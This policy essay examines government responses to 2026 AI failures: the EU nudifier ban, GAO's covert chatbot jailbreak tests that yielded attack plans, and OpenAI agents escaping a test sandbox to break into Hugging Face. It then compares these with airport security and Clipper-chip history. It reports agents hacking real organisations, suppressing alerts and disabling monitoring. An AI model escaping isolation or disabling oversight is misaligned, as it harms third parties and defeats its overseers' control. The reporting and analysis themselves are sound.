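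These regulators were asking whether one company had broken existing laws. The Commission was using the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Grok was the most visible tool for making such images, but many small websites and apps, often called nudifiers, exist almost entirely to make them. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the European rules failed victims because the strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm comes from small and often offshore sites. The rules also applied only after the harm had happened, and usually only if the victim found the image and reported it.

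Shultz and colleagues had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Those 46 were about one in six of the women in the Parliament, although the sites showed manipulated images of only eight. In many other cases, a page about the politician linked to a nudifier, or a search engine still listed a page that may no longer have existed. Even so, the legislators who voted on the ban had unusually direct experience of the problem.

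They added the ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member steering the package through Parliament, led the work on the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Grok images appeared.

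The new AI Act ban covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two conditions under which a provider breaks the law. The first is that the system is intended to make such material, as with a nudifier. The second, which applies to general image generators, is that the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

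Under this second condition, a company may offer a general image generator in the EU only if its protections against this kind of abuse are good enough. This is more realistic than officials' reported demand that Anthropic have guardrails nobody could bypass. A provider with adequate safeguards should be able to remain compliant after an occasional failure if it fixes the weakness. But "adequate" and "reliably" leave a lot to interpretation, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. It is also doubtful that the ban covers all of the images that caused the outcry, since many showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the text refers to intimate parts and explicit acts.

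The ban seems proportionate. Very few people have a legitimate need for a tool that undresses strangers, and the exception for consent protects most of those who do. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) points out that almost any portrait on the internet can be turned into a sexualised deepfake, so victims have no good way to protect themselves. The ban will mainly burden general image generators, whose filters may refuse some harmless pictures.

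Enforcement is a bigger problem. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online the day the ban took effect. The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the safeguards on the remaining sites. That could make enforcement harder, because a site can say it accepts only pictures of people who have consented.

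One day is too early to judge the law, but its fines may do little to deter the owners of these sites even later. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. For a small website, the maximum is therefore 7% of turnover, and an authority would first have to find the owner.

The Commission seems to recognise this, because it began with the companies that lead people to nudifiers. On 2 December it used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Shultz and colleagues want similar duties for payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. These firms are easier to find than the sites' owners and have more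 to lose, and one app store or payment company can cut off many nudifiers at once.

### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, posed as would-be attackers to find out whether popular chatbots would help them. They tested the safeguards that protect ordinary chatbots from misuse, including refusals, removal of dangerous answers and account suspensions.

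GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators used AI platforms to plan attacks. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It selected the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The investigators triggered every platform's safeguards and got past them each time with common techniques. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Investigators checked as much of the plans as they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and judged the plans viable.

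GAO used "viable" to mean that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*. GAO did not test every step, and some details were wrong, such as the position of roads on a map. It tested each platform only once, and Kevin Walsh, who directs its work on IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not a statistically significant sample. The tests therefore cannot show how often the safeguards fail or which company's safeguards are weakest. GAO identified the platforms only by letter and withheld details that might help an attacker.

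Four failures in four attempts is still a bad result. If the safeguards usually stopped determined users, GAO would have been very unlikely to get past them every time. It is less clear how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That is an advantage for an attacker with little skill or patience. To measure it, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to work on the same scenarios without a chatbot.

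Nobody was hurt in the tests, but gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

The companies mostly replied that their products had improved since GAO tested them. OpenAI said GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google said much the same about Gemini. SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now known, said it was working to make each model safer. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

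GAO ran its tests in about April and published the results on 18 November. Developers replaced most of their leading models in between, so it is fair to point out that the tested models were old. But a newer model is not necessarily safer, because it may also be better at planning. The companies could answer the report more convincingly by letting GAO repeat the tests on their current products.

GAO made no recommendations, but it concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. No shutdown like Fable 5's followed, although GAO's results were much more alarming.

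Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had requested the report, had the strongest reaction. She said it was "a question of when — not if" somebody would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack unless Congress acted. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks.

Republicans have shown interest too. August Pfluger, who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked GAO to study the threat of AI-enabled terrorism, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). In November 2025 the House passed Pfluger's bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess this threat every year. Neither the bill nor a hearing would require companies to change their safeguards.

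### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Such evaluations measure how well a model can attack computers, so developers have to let it try. They relied on isolation to make this acceptable, since an attack on a sealed-off practice system harms nobody. Although the evaluation was a safety test, it was acceptable only if the isolation held.

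The known harm was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The scale was more worrying, because California's complaint says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

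Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, reported that their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. There is too much activity for people to read, but a single cause could make several of these systems fail at once.

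On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers of what the US government now calls "super intelligence". The practices cover how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report such incidents. Under these practices, developers should give agents only the access they need and be able to shut them down quickly. After an incident, they should tell the government and anyone affected, and check that the environment is secure before restarting a test.

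Much of this is ordinary computer security, but the agencies also tell developers to assume that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. A developer who accepts this has to plan for isolation to fail. The agencies recommend outside auditors and, according to Johnson, warn against relying only on AI systems to control other AI systems.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions without instruction and thereby compromise the operator's limits. This definition excludes jailbreaks, so the advice applies to the break-in at Hugging Face but not to a case like the GAO tests. The advice is also not binding and carries no penalties for developers that ignore it.

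California sued OpenAI under existing laws rather than wait for new rules. On 16 November Bonta, who had also investigated xAI, filed suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a community shares. Neither law was written for AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

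According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the agents could defeat a second safeguard as well as the first.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents and fined both defendants for all of them, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Courts can count each misleading statement separately, which might make the total much larger. But the court order could matter more than the money, since a judge could require the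 kind of precautions that the federal agencies only recommend.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

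OpenAI is right that the problem is common, and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports this defence. But other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI took enough care, and they are irrelevant to whether it misled the public. The difference between 80 incidents and 27 could be innocent, for example if the company and the state counted minor incidents differently. No court has yet tested either account. OpenAI's defence is also a good argument for a general rule, since a lawsuit against one developer does not directly bind the others.

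### Victims, defendants and legal powers

Fake sexual images led to the strongest response and plans for mass-casualty attacks to the weakest, so the responses did not match the danger the safeguards were meant to prevent. This is partly reasonable, because the images hurt many people and the attack plans hurt nobody. But a government that always waits for victims will act too late against rare harms that kill many people at once.

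Visible victims seem to have helped bring about the EU ban. The Grok images appeared in public, and anybody with a photograph online could imagine being next. But California sued OpenAI even though the known damage at Hugging Face was small. Having an obvious defendant probably mattered more in that case, since OpenAI had designed the test, run it and admitted what happened. GAO's decision not to match results to platforms was sensible for security, but it left regulators with no particular company to pursue. Regulators face the same difficulty with the nudifier sites even after a ban has passed, because it is of limited use against an owner nobody can find.

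Existing legal powers affected the speed and form of the response. Ofcom and the European Commission could investigate X within weeks because they already had laws about online platforms. Bonta could sue four months after the break-in under broad consumer and nuisance laws. The federal agencies could publish advice quickly because it was not binding. Congress would have to pass a new law to set standards for chatbots, which is much harder than holding a hearing.

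Three cases are too few to establish any of this. They all attracted a lot of attention, so they provide little evidence about failures that governments ignored. The explanations also overlap, because the Grok case had visible victims, an easily identified company and regulators with existing powers. Europe might have banned nudifiers without Grok, since campaigners had complained about them for years. The cases are also at different stages. The EU had eleven months to pass its ban and bring it into force, whereas Congress has had GAO's public report for less than three weeks. If a law on chatbot safeguards passed in 2027, the response that now looks weakest would look slow instead.

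## How long restrictions last: airport checks and encryption controls

The responses to the AI failures are at most a year old, so nobody can yet say how long they will last. Restrictions on airport passengers and encryption have longer histories. American airports made most passengers take off their shoes until 2025, largely because of a failed bombing in 2001. In 1993 the US government announced a plan that would let it listen to encrypted phone calls, and a year later a researcher showed how to defeat it. By 2000 the government had given up both the plan and most of the export rules that supported it.

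### Four plots and the rules that followed

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. That November Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over passenger screening. The government also put many more armed air marshals on flights and ordered airlines to fit hardened cockpit doors to over 6,000 aircraft by April 2003.

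In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off a shoe bomb on a flight from Paris to Miami, but passengers and crew overpowered him. The TSA did not make most passengers remove their shoes until 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). AARP, an organisation for older Americans, attributes the rule to Reid's attempt and other continuing threats.

In August 2006 British police arrested a group planning to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. No airport check had failed, because the police acted before anyone boarded. Even so, Britain and the United States immediately banned almost all liquids from aircraft cabins. By the end of September American passengers could again carry liquids in containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres), and the European Union adopted the same limit in November.

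On 25 December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. The TSA then sped up its introduction of full-body scanners. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011) projected that the scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014.

The TSA has dropped a few restrictions, including its ban on ordinary cigarette lighters in 2007, but it has found most restrictions hard to remove. An official who relaxes a rule may take the blame for the next attack, whereas keeping the rule delays millions of passengers by a minute or two each. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes decision-makers as "overly fearful of negative reactions" to relaxing measures that are not worth their cost.

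If removing shoes delayed 500 million passengers a year by half a minute each, they would lose about 4 million hours in total. Nobody can say how much safer taking off their shoes made them, because there is no record of which rule prevented an attack that never happened.

On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ended the shoe rule at all American airports. She credited better technology and the layers of screening added in recent years. A week later she said the size limit on liquids "may be the next big announcement", according to Fortune (2025).

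More than a year later the limit was still in force. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* reported on 9 September 2026 that the TSA might soon allow full water bottles for some members of PreCheck, its programme for passengers who have passed a background check. The agency was not prepared to end all restrictions on liquids. In Britain, Edinburgh and Birmingham airports went further in 2025, allowing containers of up to two litres after installing new scanners.

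### The price of a life saved

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared two of the measures introduced after September 2001. They asked how much hardened cockpit doors and air marshals cost for each life they could be expected to save:

cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (expected deaths per year without the new measures × share of the risk removed)

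To estimate expected deaths, they assumed that without the new security measures, an attack like that of September 2001 would happen in the United States once every ten years. At about 3,000 deaths per attack, that averages 300 a year.

The share of the risk removed was harder to estimate. Stewart and Mueller assumed that better intelligence, policing and airport screening would prevent half of these attacks. They divided the other half equally among hardened doors, air marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew, at 16.67% each. But marshals can only help on flights they are on, and Stewart and Mueller estimated that they are on 10% of flights, so the marshals' share fell to 1.67%.

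| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Expected lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Share of risk they must remove to cost $10 million per life | 1.33% | 30% |

American regulators typically accept costs of up to $1–10 million per life saved. The doors easily meet that standard, but the marshals fall far short of it. The marshals had made 59 arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism. The third measure, resistance by passengers, costs nothing, and Stewart and Mueller suspect it matters most. Before 2001, crews and passengers usually cooperated with hijackers because most hijackings ended in negotiation, but they would not cooperate now.

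The method counts only deaths, although an attack on this scale also destroys buildings and disrupts the economy. Suppose each attack caused $200 billion of such damage. One attack every ten years would then cost an average of $20 billion a year, and the marshals' 1.67% share would be worth about $330 million, still much less than the $900 million they cost.

The shares are more open to dispute because they rest on judgement, not data. Hijackers do not know which flights carry marshals, so marshals on one flight in ten might deter more than one hijacker in ten. Stewart and Mueller reply that the marshals would have to remove 30% of the risk to be worth their cost, and that nobody has shown a deterrent effect of that size. The government could have better evidence than it publishes. The Star Tribune's *America's sky police should be asked to stand down*, an opinion article that relies on Stewart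 and Mueller's estimates, concedes that little information about the programme is public.

The assumed rate of attacks is also a guess. If such an attack happened only once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, still within the regulators' range, and the marshals would cost $1.8 billion. The ranking of the two measures is therefore much more reliable than either figure. The government has kept the marshals, even though Stewart and Mueller estimated in a later book, described by Ohio State University's Mershon Center, that the program cost more than $1 billion a year and reduced the risk by only 0.2%.

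### The locked door on the Germanwings flight

Hardened doors score very well in this analysis, but the formula omits deaths that a door might cause. On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain tried to break the door down, but airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after 2001 to withstand forced entry.

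The crash killed as many people as Stewart and Mueller expected the doors to save in three years. The comparison is rough because their estimate covers hijackings in the United States and depends on an assumed rate of attacks. The doors are probably still worth having, but they keep out rescuers as well as hijackers, so passengers depend more on whoever is in the cockpit.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Stewart and Mueller quote, had already described how a hijacker could take over a bulletproof cockpit, "turning a security countermeasure into a vulnerability". In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out the co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people.

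Within days of the Germanwings crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed the advice in 2016, and Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice in 2017. European regulators kept the locked cockpit doors but later required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before hiring them and to give them access to support programmes.

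### The Clipper chip

Encryption also protects whoever holds the key, whether a bank or a drug dealer. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls between ordinary telephones. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that they persuaded AT&T to replace its encryption with a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the US government.

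The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, on 16 April 1993. It offered stronger encryption than most commercial products, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. NIST would hold one half of each key and the Treasury Department the other, so that neither could listen to calls alone. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves.

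Buying a Clipper telephone was voluntary, but the government hoped to make the chip a standard by buying large numbers itself, and it could also use its export rules. Americans were free to use any encryption within the United States, but the rules treated strong encryption as a munition and generally barred companies from exporting products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key was already weak, and in January 1997 somebody broke one in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Most companies did not want to make a separate version for export, so the rules also weakened the products Americans bought.

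The held keys were the safeguard this plan depended on. Officials were willing to let strong encryption spread only because they expected to be able to read what it protected.

The public disliked the Clipper proposal from the start. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, report that NIST received 320 comments on it, only two of them favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed it. By then the government had adopted Clipper as a standard for its own agencies.

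### The flaw and its effect

The NSA had given Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research division, Bell Laboratories, samples of a related device to experiment with. In 1994 he found that a user could keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access to the key. He sent his paper to the NSA, which took it good-naturedly. In June, *The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page.

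The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It correctly noted that the flaw did not expose users' conversations to outsiders and that the technique was too slow for most telephone calls. It added that its researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the government's access, and that such a person would more likely use a different product.

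This was a reasonable defence of the chip, but it weakened the case for the policy. If criminals could buy something else, Clipper would mainly give the police access to the communications of people who were not trying to hide.

Historians disagree about how much the flaw mattered. Kehl and colleagues, who wrote for a think tank that supports strong encryption, call it the "final death blow" for Clipper. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in the dispute, including former officials, and none named the flaw as the decisive reason key escrow failed. The government was still promoting key escrow in 1997, three years after Blaze's paper. Blaze writes only that the flaw "may have helped accelerate" the end, and thinks that the cost of special hardware and the danger of storing so many keys would have doomed the plan anyway.

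These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the chip from the policy. The flaw helped discredit the chip, which only AT&T built into a full product, but the policy survived in a different form. By 1996 the administration was proposing that private companies hold the keys rather than federal agencies. It also offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop systems that gave the police access.

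### Why the government retreated

The companies wanted to export their products without the held keys. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA Data Security led the lobbying and argued that foreign customers would never buy a product that the US government could unlock. Most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed considered this argument decisive. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, thought privacy groups could not have won alone, but said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". He also recalled that nobody had examined the companies' claim about foreign customers very closely.

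Interviews given more than 20 years later are imperfect evidence, and only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached took part. But other evidence supports the companies' claim. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. Without those governments' support, American companies would have had to sell products with key escrow against competitors' products without it.

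Those competitors already existed. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of the products used strong encryption. The administration replied that few people used the strong products, and a count of products does not measure how many people use them. Foreign sales of American encryption also had an advantage for the government. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that it was better for foreigners to buy American products than Israeli or Russian ones "that we didn't know anything about".

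There was also no disaster that officials could blame on encryption. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and defended Clipper in public, later said that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. The attacks of September 2001 came after the rules had changed, and the same attacks in 1995 might have led to a different law. Two days after the 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then web browsers and online shops around the world depended on strong encryption.

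The government relaxed its encryption export controls in several steps. In *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), the White House ended the requirement that companies exporting 56-bit products plan for access to keys. A year later, in *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put this into effect in January 2000 with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Some controls remained, but they no longer kept strong encryption out of ordinary products.

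The harm that police had predicted was slow to appear. Blaze notes that American investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures exclude cases where police did not try a wiretap, and they predate Apple's and Google's decisions to encrypt smartphones by default. The argument over access began again in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Baker still believes that the NSA was right about the danger but expected it too soon.

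### What ended the restrictions

Better technology let officials end the shoe rule without appearing to accept more risk, but it probably does not explain the timing. PreCheck members had kept their shoes on since 2011, so the TSA had already relied on its other checks for trusted passengers for 14 years. Noem also wanted faster queues before the football World Cup and the Olympics, according to Due (2025), in *DHS*. Technology undermined the encryption restriction more directly, because ordinary software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, while Clipper needed a special chip.

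Organised opposition ended key escrow because a few large companies expected to lose a great deal of money. Airline passengers are far more numerous, but each loses too little to campaign about it. PreCheck probably weakens the pressure further, since the people who fly most can pay for a shorter queue. Opposition can also keep a restriction in place. In March 2013 the TSA announced that it would allow small pocket knives on aircraft again, arguing that hardened cockpit doors meant the knives could no longer be used to bring down an airliner. Flight attendants, whom those doors do not protect, campaigned against the change alongside airlines and members of Congress, and the TSA abandoned it in June.

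Courts had less effect than either. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software, holding that computer code is speech and that the export rules restricted it unconstitutionally. The government moved the rules to another department and kept them in force. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's work on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that the lawsuits never came up in its policy briefings as a reason to change course. A former NSA official, however, considered them the main cause of the retreat. The lawsuits may have mattered more to the export rules than to key escrow, since an appeals court sided with Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the White House announced its new policy. At airports, an appeals court ruled in 2011 that the TSA should have asked for public comment before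 making body scanners a routine check. The court let the TSA keep using the scanners, and the agency issued its final rule in 2016.

A review date helped end the encryption controls. When the administration loosened them in September 1998, it promised to review the policy in a year. Exactly one year later, the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) presented a much larger change as the result of that review. The pressure for change came from industry, but the scheduled review gave companies something to prepare for and let officials change course without admitting defeat.

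A deadline can also pass without any change. The European Union set April 2013 as the date for ending its limits on liquids, then abandoned it because screening everyone's bottles at once threatened to cause serious disruption at airports. Still, the deadline forced officials to explain why the limits had to stay. The TSA never faced a public deadline for its shoe rule. American copyright law puts the burden on people who want exemptions from its ban, because the exemptions expire every three years while the ban stays in place. The controls on Fable 5 had no end date either, but they lasted only 18 days because the Commerce Department was negotiating with a single company that badly wanted its product back.

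## Why some failures lead to tighter rules and others do not

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model over a jailbreak that had harmed nobody. Four months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, federal agencies published voluntary advice. Political scientists have studied such differences in government response for decades, mostly after disasters like oil spills and terrorist attacks. They disagree about whether the response depends mainly on the failure, on the proposals that happen to be ready, or on what politicians stand to gain.

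### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. It reveals a harm that people had overlooked and gives groups that already wanted change a better argument. John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda, and Thomas Birkland developed the idea further.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock over American oil pollution law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. In a later article, Birkland concluded that most focusing events change what policymakers discuss, but that the effects vary with the type of event and the groups active in the field. Getting an issue discussed is much easier than getting a law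 passed. GAO's chatbot tests, for example, have so far led to a promise of hearings.

A law becomes possible when three processes, which Kingdon called streams, come together. Kingdon called this period a policy window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes all three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see something as a matter for the government, sometimes because of a major event. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals, and the strongest are technically sound and easy to carry out. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood make action more or less attractive.

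The EU's ban on nudifiers fits this account well. Grok had made the problem obvious, Parliament was already considering a package of amendments that could include a ban, and many members had reason to take the matter personally.

Kingdon drew the theory from 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. The theory is better at describing how a law passed than at predicting which laws will pass, because after a proposal fails, an analyst can easily decide that one of the streams was missing.

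### Long neglect and sudden change

A small failure sometimes causes a very large change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A government can attend to only a few issues at once, so it leaves the rest to specialists, who make only small changes from year to year while warnings accumulate. When an issue finally gets attention, politicians respond to years of neglected warnings all together and often go too far. Baumgartner and Jones called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of change.

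Much of the evidence comes from budgets. If governments adjusted smoothly to new information, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. In American federal budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found far more tiny changes than a bell curve would produce, and more very large ones. Moshe Maor argues in *Disproportionate policy response* that, if the theory is right, swings between underreaction and overreaction are normal.

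On this view, the response to a bypass depends partly on how many earlier warnings officials ignored. The theory does not predict when the sudden change will come or which failure will trigger it.

### Fear and the urge to act

In a 1999 article, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how public attention to a danger can grow through repetition. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A frightening story gets people talking, the talk makes the danger seem more common, and more people repeat the story. Some people trust what others appear to believe, while others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade and argued that activists and politicians sometimes start one deliberately.

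One example is TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off Long Island in July 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and the government tightened airport security within weeks. Investigators later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had probably exploded.

The psychology has more support than the rest of the chain. *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change* (Maor, Tosun and Jordan, 2017) summarises research in which people overestimate particular hazards and then demand excessive precautions, which politicians supply if doing so wins votes. One example it gives is France, which banned fracking after mass protests. But public alarm can also be justified. The outcry over Grok spread much as Kuran and Sunstein describe, and it was a response to real harm.

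The risk-regulation reflex, a term from Dutch policy debates, describes politicians' familiar habit of responding to accidents with new rules. A minister who explains that some accidents are unavoidable looks heartless, so the minister may announce a rule to look responsible before anybody has checked whether it would have prevented the accident. People use the term only for responses they already consider excessive, so it is of little help in predicting which failures will lead to such a response.

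### Powers that outlast the crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs, a critic of big government, argued that the American government gained powers in the two world wars and the Depression and gave only some of them back. He compared this to a ratchet, which turns easily in one direction and resists turning back. Some powers remain because new agencies have staff who want to keep their jobs, some businesses benefit from the new rules, and the public gets used to them. For example, American employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do.

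Counterterrorism spending followed a similar course, rising from about $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008 and then falling to $175 billion by 2017, according to estimates by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Much of the money paid for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so these figures are a poor measure of how airport checks changed. The ratchet is also hard to prove, because governments grew in most rich countries during the twentieth century and might have gained some of these powers without a crisis.

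### Maor's account of overreaction

Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, calls a policy an overreaction if its costs are too high given its benefits. Maor counts costs that people perceive as well as those an economist could measure, so a policy can be an overreaction in this sense without being overreach.

Maor starts from the finding that many people put too much faith in their own intuitions. The 2012 article then classifies overreactions by whether a negative or a positive event set them off, and by whether policymakers overestimated the information they had or judged it accurately. This gives four modes. Applied to DNA screening, with invented examples, they look like this:

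- **Negative event, overestimated.** A researcher gets one forbidden order past a supplier. Officials conclude that screening has collapsed everywhere and ban the sale of DNA by mail.
- **Negative event, accurately judged.** Officials understand that the same test exposed a small gap, but still choose a ban.
- **Positive event, overestimated.** New screening software does well in one trial. Officials assume it will do as well everywhere and make every laboratory buy it.
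- **Positive event, accurately judged.** The software really is that good, but officials also impose it on school laboratories that never order anything dangerous.

Most writing on overreaction is about disasters, but success can also lead to bad rules. Maor also argues that each mode relies on its own set of policy tools, which produce excessive costs once in place.

If officials overestimated the Fable 5 jailbreak, thinking it unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, a quick independent test might have changed their minds. But better information would have made no difference if they knew the jailbreak was narrow and wanted to restrict foreign access anyway.

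The 2012 article attributes overreaction mainly to misplaced confidence. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders also overreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. They may pander to voters' existing views or take an extreme position to stand out, and they prefer issues where they can easily claim credit. Fear of blame tends to have the opposite effect at first. A leader may deliberately do too little to avoid blame, and may overreact later.

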